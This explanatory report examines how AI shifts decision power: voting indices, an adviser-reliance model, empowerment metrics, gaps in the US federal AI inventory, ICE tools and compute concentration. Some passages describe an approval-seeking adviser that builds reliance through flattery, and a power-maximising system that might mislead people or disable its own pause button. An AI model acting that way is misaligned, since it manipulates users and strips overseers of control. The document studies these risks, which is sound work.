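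In the original committee, each person scores 20% on both indices. With the AI gatekeeper, the AI system is critical in all 16 decisive groups and each of the five people is critical in six, which makes 16 + 5 × 6 = 46 cases. The Banzhaf index is therefore 16/46 (35%) for the AI system and 6/46 (13%) for each person. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the AI system makes the group decisive whenever at least three of the five people have joined before it. That happens in half of all possible joining orders, so the AI system scores 50% and each person 10%.

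The two figures rest on different assumptions about how groups form, so neither is the true one. They add to the coalition count by showing that the gatekeeper has between two and a half and five times as much voting power as any one person.

Both indices are based on the voting rules and ignore who tends to agree with whom. This is a serious gap for AI agents, because two agents that run on the same model may nearly always agree. If the two agents on the hospital committee vote independently, each scores 20% on both indices, for a total of 40%. If they always vote alike, they are in effect one member with two votes and score 50% on both indices. They then need the support of only one of the three people. The coalition count has the same weakness. It includes six coalitions of two people and one agent, but if the agents always vote alike, the second agent would also join, making one of the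 two people unnecessary.

### Influence without a vote

An AI system can also settle decisions without holding a seat or controlling the agenda. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Without the practitioners' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour on four analytical choices and the final recommendation. The practitioners chose the option the agent favoured on 86% of the analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance.

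In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the analytical choices also predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Yet more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. In the RAND model, each practitioner would be a decisive coalition of one human.

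The trial comes close to measuring the subtraction in Dahl's definition of power. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Because both options were defensible, going along with the agent may have been reasonable. Herdagdelen and colleagues cannot say whether the agent persuaded participants or participants let it decide. But for these choices the coin had far more influence than the expert, which is worrying if the expert's job is to check the AI.

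*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how such influence grows over time. In the model, a person follows the adviser's message with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. If the model describes the participants in the trial, ε is about 0.72, because 72% following the agent and the other 28% splitting evenly would give the observed 86%. The model leaves out people who use the advice to form a different plan of their own.

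From one round to the next, ε changes as follows:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly a message builds reliance. Flattery, for example, would have a high η. Oberman's everyday example is a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and after a year can't reconstruct the route alone.

Oberman measures the person's power as the best result she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. In his simplest example, a person values a hard task at 1 and an easy alternative at 0, and would always choose the hard task if left alone. If an adviser might recommend the easy one, she can guarantee only 1 − ε per round.

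An adviser rewarded for approval may have a reason to build reliance. In the example, a message that does so lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises ε by 0.01 at first, which adds 0.01 of approval in each later round. The adviser discounts each round by 5%. In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 later rounds add only 0.097 after discounting, less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds they add 0.102, and the best strategy changes. The threshold depends on invented parameters, but the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that a test of short conversations could miss behaviour that benefits the adviser only in long ones.

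A check before release has a similar problem, because ε can be low at first and rise later. Oberman finds that a fixed cap on ε would limit how much of the guarantee the person loses, and that clearing the adviser's influence often enough would remove the incentive to build it. Neither measure would undo the effects of decisions the person has already made on bad advice.

The model also gives a definite result for the chameleon, an actor who only recommends what others were already going to do. Dahl's subtraction gives such an adviser no power, because the advice doesn't change behaviour. On Oberman's measure, the person advised still loses control, because she would go along if the adviser began to recommend something else. Oberman's measure seems better for early warning but worse for recording harm that has already happened.

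### What a person could still achieve

Researchers in AI have other measures that start from a person's options. One is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about what happens next:

empowerment = the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(action; next state),

where I stands for mutual information. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. A patient who can get any one of four treatments by asking for it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If her insurer picks a treatment at random whatever she asks for, she has none. Empowerment captures whether actions make a difference, but the four treatments count equally whether they are all good or all useless. Oberman objects that it therefore cannot show how much a person has lost by her own lights.

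In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER, which is roughly how well an actor could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. POWER takes account of what outcomes are worth, but the score depends on which goals the researcher includes and how likely each one is. It can also be high because of luck rather than control. For example, a patient who gets excellent care no matter what she asks for has high POWER even though she has no control over her care.

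Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count roughly how many goals a person could reach, given what she knows, how well she can reason and what others do. Their measure is

W = log₂ (sum over all goals of Vᶻ),

where V is the probability that she reaches a goal if she pursues it, and z is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. With z = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Empowerment would be 1 bit in both cases.

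The measure also falls if a person has more options than she can handle, whereas maximizing empowerment would mean giving her as many as possible. This is useful for judging AI systems that offer people long menus.

Heitzig and Potham then specify how to combine different people's scores, which the other measures do not. A person with W bits contributes −1/2ᵂ to the total. If one person drops from 1 bit to 0, their contribution falls from −0.5 to −1, which lowers the total by 0.5. Another person who starts at 1 bit can raise the total by less than 0.5, however powerful they become, because their contribution can approach 0 but never reach it. So no gain to someone who already has at least 1 bit can compensate for taking away another person's last choice between two options.

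Heitzig and Potham intend the measure as a goal for AI systems, and tested it in a simulation with a robot and a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But they also found situations in which such a system might mislead people about each other's behaviour, or disable its own pause button because it estimates that its help is so useful. A person's score could then go up while she loses the ability to stop the machine.

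These measures describe power better than a list of coalitions does, but they need a model of every relevant action, its consequences and people's mistakes. Such a model exists for a simulated grid but not for a hospital. Counting coalitions is more practical for real institutions because a researcher can at least start from their written rules.

### Where the coalitions would come from

For a committee, parliament or company board, the rules often state who can propose, vote and veto. They are less helpful where AI does work the rules don't mention, as allegedly happened at Cigna. Government registers of AI systems might supply some of the missing information, but counting who actually has power also requires evidence of how people use the systems.

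Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. These are easier to record than coalitions. The override rate is ambiguous, since people may accept a recommendation because they agree with it. Randomised trials like the one by Herdagdelen and colleagues would therefore be a valuable supplement.

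RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. The two RAND researchers want benchmarks that measure when AI reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the options. Measuring this for a model in isolation will be difficult, since the same model could check spelling in one hospital and draw up a committee's shortlist in another. Their recommendation to track the same decision processes over time seems more promising, because it would allow a before-and-after comparison and show the cumulative effect of small changes that look harmless individually.

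A list of voters leaves out some human influence, including the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues say people have because institutions need their labour. The hospital's nurses have no seat on the committee, but the committee could hardly fund a treatment that they all refused to give. A researcher could add the nurses to every coalition as veto holders, and remove them if robots replaced them, but the count would then depend heavily on how many forms of refusal the researcher chose to include.

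A count that divides members only into humans and AI systems also misses shifts in power between people. Suppose the two AI agents on the committee follow the chair's instructions. The chair can then fund any treatment alone, but the count would show a coalition of one person and two AI agents, wrongly suggesting that AI systems had gained power. Researchers could correct this by recording who controls each AI agent and counting the votes a person controls as that person's own. They would also need to record which humans hold the remaining seats, because a committee of five company executives has the same coalitions as a committee of five patients.

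## Government registers of AI systems as maps of who decides

Counting the people and AI systems behind government decisions requires a list of the systems. The US government publishes one, the AI use-case inventory. It began with an executive order in December 2020, and Congress later wrote it into law. Each year, federal agencies report their uses of AI to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. A "use case" is one application of AI to one job, such as summarising patients' records for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

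### What the 2025 edition lists

The latest edition covers 2025, and OMB completed it in April 2026. It lists 3,611 use cases at 41 agencies, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth at 105%, but it starts from an early total for 2024 that did not yet include departments such as Transportation and Education (BABL AI, *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*).

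Even the lower figure overstates how fast AI spread. NASA went from 18 reported use cases to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributes the jump to changes in reporting, not a major change in use. Comparisons with other countries' registers, such as the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard or the Dutch algorithm register, are even harder because each government has its own rules on what to list.

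Most entries don't describe working systems. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that rebuilds the inventory from OMB's data file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 1,479 that agencies have not yet deployed, 440 pilots and 314 retired uses. The remaining entries don't give a stage.

Agencies may also report 20 common uses collectively, without describing each one. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists drafting documents, writing code and summarising long reports among them. These uses are mostly harmless, but an official who reads only the summary of a report depends on the AI system to include what matters, which is a mild form of the agenda control that the RAND researchers worry about.

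### Which systems count as high-impact

Agencies must answer questions about safeguards only for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The 2025 edition has 445 of these, or 12% of the total. Veterans Affairs reports 215, the Justice Department 114 and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 55. The Department of Health and Human Services lists the most use cases of any agency, 447, but classifies only two as high-impact.

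Agencies initially presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact and then decided that they were not. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 editions and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

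The "principal basis" test makes the inventory least informative about decisions that an official formally makes with help from AI, which is where it would be most useful. The agency can argue that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision, and then it doesn't have to answer the questions about oversight. Just Security found signs of this in the 2024 inventory, where DHS often seemed to treat human review of an output as enough to take a tool out of the stricter category.

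Two more recent cases follow the same pattern. DHS says that ELITE, a tool for finding people to deport, is not high-impact because its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* objects that the tool helps officers decide which neighbourhoods to raid. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants are probably not high-impact either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

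Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Using that test would close the loophole, but it might also cover search engines and spreadsheets, and agencies would then have to test many trivial tools. A better question, based on Dahl's subtraction, is how often the decision would be different without the AI's output. Agencies would need evidence to answer that, whereas they can satisfy a definition by naming a human decision-maker.

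### Missing answers

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from April 2025, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. For each deployed high-impact use, the inventory has questions about testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and feedback. Three more questions bear directly on who has control:

- whether operators get enough training to interpret the output and act on it;
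- whether there is a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm;
- whether an affected person can appeal or contest the outcome.

AI Analytics counted the answers for all 445 high-impact uses:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

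Of the 128 uses whose owners answered the question about appeals, 16, or one in eight, had an established appeal process. The figure of 16 out of all 445 uses is not the compliance rate, because the 445 include pilots and unfinished systems whose owners don't have to answer. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. The public can't check whether a safeguard exists when its entry is blank, though a blank doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing.

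Even complete answers would leave out much of the information needed to map decision rights. OMB doesn't ask who makes the final decision, whether that person may depart from the AI's output, or how often anyone does. A "yes" to the fail-safe question doesn't show whether a person takes over when the system fails.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make high-impact uses meet the requirements or end them, though several exceptions were available. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must then tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with its reasons. Such exceptions can be common. For the 2024 edition, OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, when the inventory listed 227 as affecting rights or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*.

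Agencies can also relabel a system. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS updated its inventory only in July. By then it had moved a licence plate reader from "deployed" back to "pilot", where limited projects are exempt from the minimum practices. It had also downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and erased the answers about the tool's safeguards, but it had filled in most of the missing answers for the uses that remained high-impact.

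### What the inventory leaves out

The largest exemption is for national security. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't report to the inventory, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. The Defense Department had 378 AI use cases in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on responsible use in the military from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That count shows that the gap is large but not how much it matters, since a single targeting system can matter more than hundreds of office tools.

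Agencies may also withhold entries from the public if a law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment. Such withholding accounts for much of the difference between the internal and public lists at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March audit of the IRS, found 126 active uses on the agency's internal inventory, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

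The internal list was also incomplete. GAO found that it left out several AI tools for building criminal cases. The IRS started work in November 2022 on a system to identify possible insider threats among its own users, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025.

Other investigators have found similar gaps. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) cites lawsuit documents showing that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration found an unlisted $300,000 pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though it might flag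 people's loans as fraudulent.

All these omissions involve tools for investigating people. That may partly reflect where auditors and lawyers chose to look, but investigators also have the most reason to keep their methods secret. Researchers should therefore not treat the inventory as a random sample of federal AI.

### A map of one system

DHS's *Hurricane Score* entry has an answer to every question about safeguards, which makes the system a good one to map. ICE used the score in a programme that supervises immigrants outside detention while their cases proceed. Officers periodically review each participant and decide whether to tighten or relax supervision, which can involve check-ins, home visits and monitoring technology.

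From February 2019, an officer or analyst could enter details of a case into a statistical model that ICE had built from closed cases. The model returned a score from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the highest estimated risk that the person would abscond. Its inputs included age and sex.

| Decision right | Before the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria | ICE managers and the officer | The same people, plus the ICE staff who chose the model's data and variables |
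| Propose a level of supervision | The officer | The officer, with the score as a prompt |
| Decide | The officer | The officer |
| Override | Presumably the officer's superiors | The officer can disregard the score, and superiors can presumably overrule the officer |
| Be affected | Participants and their families | Participants and their families |
| Appeal | Unclear | Nobody can appeal the score |
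| Switch the system off | There was no system | ICE |

The "before" column is partly a guess, because it assumes that officers made the same kind of individual decision before 2019 that ICE describes now. Heritage Foundation (2023) likewise notes that ICE officers, not the contractor that runs the programme, chose the level of supervision.

The clearest change is in the first row. An officer's judgement affects her own cases, but the people who built the model could influence thousands of cases by choosing a variable. The register has no field for their names or reasons.

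The safeguards are also weaker than the answers suggest. DHS reported an independent review, but its own chief AI officer carried it out. DHS described a fail-safe as "not applicable" and said that law, operational limits or government-wide guidance ruled out an appeal. These answers count as complete, although they give a participant no way to challenge a wrong score.

Mackler also describes a feedback loop. The model took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring someone, so closer monitoring raised the score, which could then justify still closer monitoring. An officer could break the loop only if she noticed that the score partly reflected her own earlier decision.

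ICE had the power to stop using the Hurricane Score and had done so by July 2026. Participants had no such power, and retiring the score could not undo seven years of supervision decisions.

### Formal and real authority

According to the map, officers made the decision both before and after ICE introduced the score. Economists would call this *formal authority*, the right to decide, as distinct from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Someone with formal authority lacks real authority when she doesn't have the time or information to use it. Suppose a proper check of one score takes an hour and one score in 50 is badly wrong. An officer would then need about 50 hours to find one bad error. If her caseload doesn't allow that, the score will in practice determine the outcome of most of her cases.

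In some agencies, staff cuts make this likely. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer has the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. His approach would at least be candid, since a reviewer with no time to review gives a false impression of control.

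Lack of time also affects what officials see. ICE has planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to monitor social media for leads, and has bought access to a platform that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day, according to Mackler. Thirty people each reading one post a second for eight hours would get through about 0.01% of that number, so the software would have to choose nearly everything they read.

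Rules can also limit an official's real authority. Mackler reports that when the immigration service's software flags an asylum application, the officer needs special authorisation to raise the finding in the interview, and nobody tells the applicant about the flag. Without it, the officer can't ask the applicant about the finding, which would be the easiest way to discover that the software is wrong.

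Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that ICE officers use to identify people in the field, may be a more extreme case. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, cites a DHS policy that face recognition may not be the sole basis for enforcement. But according to Just Futures Law (2026), ICE officials have said that they treat a match as "definitive" and that officers may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. Both are advocacy groups that oppose the app, and neither has measured how often officers do this. If these accounts are accurate, a database match can in practice settle a decision that the policy leaves to the officer.

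ICE deployed the Mobile Fortify app in May 2025, but DHS's 2025 AI inventory listed the app's testing, operator training, fail-safe and appeal process as "in progress". According to the entry, ICE had not tested the underlying models, which belong to another part of DHS.

### Why override rates are hard to interpret

Officials may rarely override a system because its recommendations are good or because they approve them without checking, so the override rate alone is not a reliable measure of real authority. The table shows three imaginary offices that each handle 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them.

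| Office | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors caught | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful officials | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Poor system, officials spot only glaring errors | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| Poor system, officials override at random | 200 | 20 | about 4 | about 2% |

The override rate is 2% in all three. To tell the offices apart, an auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong.

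A higher override rate doesn't guarantee independence either. Participants in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues went against the AI agent on 14% of the analytical choices, which would look like healthy scepticism if it weren't compared with chance.

Overrides can also become rare because the system has changed to fit officials' decisions. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish 2020) describes another program, the Risk Classification Assessment, which ICE has used since 2012 to recommend whom to detain and whom to release. The department's inspector general called it ineffective for release decisions (DHS OIG 2015). Over time, the program recommended release or bond for fewer categories of people, while officers detained nearly everyone without bond. When a program changes in this direction, officers have less reason to override it, but they have not lost any authority to it. Detainees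 have lost a possible check on the officers.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes planting errors, which would be useful here because an auditor rarely knows which real recommendations are wrong. For a tool like the Hurricane Score, an auditor could add invented files to the officers' queue. One might pair a score of 5 with ten years of perfect attendance at hearings, and another might pair a score of 1 with several missed appointments. The auditor would remove the files before anyone acted on them.

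The errors should go in both directions, so that an officer who distrusts all high scores doesn't catch every one. They should also vary in difficulty, because an officer who catches a glaring contradiction may still miss subtler mistakes. There also have to be enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If officers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%. With 120 of 200, it narrows to between 53% and 67%.

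A low catch rate alone doesn't show that the officers defer to the AI, since they might judge such files badly without it. The auditor could therefore give a random half of the officers the same files without a score. If 70% of that half choose the right level of supervision, and only 40% of the officers who see the wrong score do, then by Dahl's subtraction the wrong score has lowered the share of correct choices by 30 percentage points.

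The reply to that post accepts that such tests would catch many failures of oversight, but not those with institutional causes. An officer who relaxes supervision despite a score of 5 may be held responsible if the person disappears, but hardly anyone will blame her for following the score. So she might flag an error in a test but leave the same error uncorrected in a real case.

This seems right, but it is a reason to extend the test. An auditor could leave the planted files in the system for longer and record whether the officer changed the outcome, who had to approve the change, and how long it took. The auditor could then interview officers who noticed an error but let it stand, and ask why. If most say they feared blame, better training will not help much, and the agency would do better to protect officers who override the score in good faith.

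## Concentration in AI computing power and in the market for models

An agency, insurer or hospital that wants to replace a faulty AI system needs another supplier with a better one. How much choice it has depends on the companies that develop models and those that own the chips the models run on. The capacity of these chips, which researchers call *compute*, is probably the best-measured resource in the debate about AI and power, because chips are expensive physical objects and the companies that sell them report their revenue.

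### Who owns the chips

No public record lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, works out who they are from other data:

1. It estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices.
2. It divides the chips among buyers. Google's own chips (TPUs) count as Google's, and Amazon's Trainium chips as Amazon's. For Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI compute, Epoch starts from the company's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It then uses financial analysts' estimates to split that half.
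3. It checks the split against the buyers' capital spending.
4. It converts all the chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent.

After checking against capital spending, Epoch raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 to about 13%. Analysts had put the share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed the same, Nvidia chips would have taken up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than the year before, which is unlikely because AI drove the spending up.

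Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method ignores memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot for running models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by a measure that includes them, but only 2.6-fold by the chips' rated speed. A company with the newest chips may therefore have more of the useful capacity than its share of H100-equivalents suggests.

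By this method, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These estimates conflict with Stead and Hobbs's claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds. Meta owned about 10%, which leaves about 61% for the other four companies, and less than that for Amazon, Microsoft and Google without Oracle.

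The size of the five companies' share is less certain than its growth. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about 5%. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The correction alone could explain the difference between two-thirds and the later figure of 71%, but the share rose by about seven or eight percentage points in both estimates.

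Epoch appears not to have published a newer ownership share by early December 2026, although the stock of chips has grown quickly since the last one. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of the total sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nvidia's latest sales give a rough idea of who is buying. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, or 56%, to the largest cloud and internet companies. These companies also make their own chips, so they have probably kept most of their lead.

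### Who uses them

Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them had for research, training and running models in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
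| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The evidence behind these figures varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into a number of chips. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives nearly the same number, 1.64 million.

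The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is separating the computing power used by their AI laboratories from that used by the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

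The five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide at the time, so the five used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

### One index, several markets

Competition authorities often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market:

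HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and two equal firms score 50² + 50² = 5,000. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated under their 2023 merger guidelines, which they kept after the change of administration in 2025. The agencies presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100. The Justice Department calls markets between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated.

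For the five developers, the median estimates give

28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220.

The index stays above 1,800 even with the uncertainty in the estimates. If the five were as equal as their 90% ranges allow, it would be about 2,060. If DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom, it would be about 2,810. Several estimates would have to be wrong in particular directions at once for the index to reach either figure, so a proper 90% range for it would be narrower.

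But the 2,220 mostly reflects the decision to count five companies. Five equal firms would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, so a list of the top five in any industry would count as highly concentrated. The other 220 points come from differences in size. The thresholds are also conventions, and until 2023 the US agencies reserved "highly concentrated" for markets above 2,500.

Among owners worldwide, Google's 25% share adds 625 points (25 squared) to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If the other four split their 46% evenly, each has 11.5% and together they add 529 points, for a total of about 1,150. This is a minimum because an uneven split would raise the index, as would counting the owners of the remaining 29%. Epoch estimates that Google's TPUs are equivalent to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100s. Across that range, the minimum goes from about 1,050 to 1,240 if everyone's other chips stay the same.

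The index has a rough upper limit of about 1,620, which would still mean only moderate concentration. This limit assumes that one of the companies besides Meta is as large as Google and that no owner outside the five holds more than 5%.

Other definitions of the market give very different results:

| Market | What the shares measure | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading developers, end of 2025 | Compute used | About 2,220 |
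| Everyone who uses AI compute, end of 2025 | Compute running | At least about 325 |
| Everyone who owns AI chips, end of 2025 | Compute owned | At least about 1,150 |
| Pure-play foundries, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | At least 5,625 |
| Countries, since 2022 | Where compute ended up | At least about 5,280 |

The second row includes the same five developers as the first but divides their compute by the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. If new chips took longer to install and only 12 million were running, the minimum would be about 580.

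Pure-play foundries only make chips designed by other companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, earned 75% of their combined revenue, according to Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). This figure covers all kinds of chips and excludes Samsung, which makes chips for itself as well as for others. But even if ownership of AI chips were spread across many more companies, those companies could still depend on the same few factories.

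The last row uses an estimate reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) that 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The merger thresholds don't apply to countries, but the row is relevant to the worry that a government could order companies on its territory to stop serving foreigners.

Competition authorities define a market by asking what customers could switch to if prices rose. Researchers can assess power in a similar way, by asking who could withhold something and what the other side could use instead.

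### Renting from a rival

OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Google and SpaceX also develop models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the computing power Anthropic had in December 2025. Google also rents computing power from SpaceX.

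*Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes how large technology companies also hold growing but non-controlling stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The HHI of 2,220 does not reflect these ties because it treats the five developers as independent. The indices of voting power had the same weakness, because they treated AI agents that always vote alike as independent voters.

A compute supplier has power over an AI developer only if it can credibly threaten to withdraw its chips. One way to measure this is by the share of its compute a developer would lose if its largest supplier stopped serving it. Epoch estimates that Anthropic was getting 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents from Amazon's Trainium data centres at the end of 2025. Without them, Anthropic would have lost between 42% and 59% of its compute, by the median estimate, and it also rents other chips from Amazon.

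Cutting Anthropic off would have hurt Amazon as well. If Trainium chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity, which Epoch considers plausible, Anthropic was using about 58% of the Trainium2 chips Amazon had installed. Amazon would have needed to find other customers for those chips, and few other customers use them. In Kim and colleagues' proposed index, Anthropic's loss would be the cost to B and Amazon's the cost to A, and both are high here. So Amazon can probably bargain hard over prices but can't cut Anthropic off without a large loss of its own.

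A chip shortage would give more power to the companies that own chips and less to those that rent them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts growth in demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for supply. In a shortage, an owner can easily replace a renter, but a renter may wait a long time for new chips. The exact balance of power depends on contract terms that are mostly secret, such as notice periods and who gets priority when chips are scarce. Publishing those terms would reveal more about who can cut off whom than more precise figures for ownership shares would.

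The AI laboratories that rent computing power are also becoming larger and more independent. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes AI laboratories as becoming "hyperscalers", the industry's term for the largest builders of data centres.

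In a simple example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Epoch doubts that spending on chips can keep growing fast enough to sustain this unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A concentration index based on who owns the chips could fall as more companies buy their own, even as one based on who uses them rises.

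### Whether customers can leave

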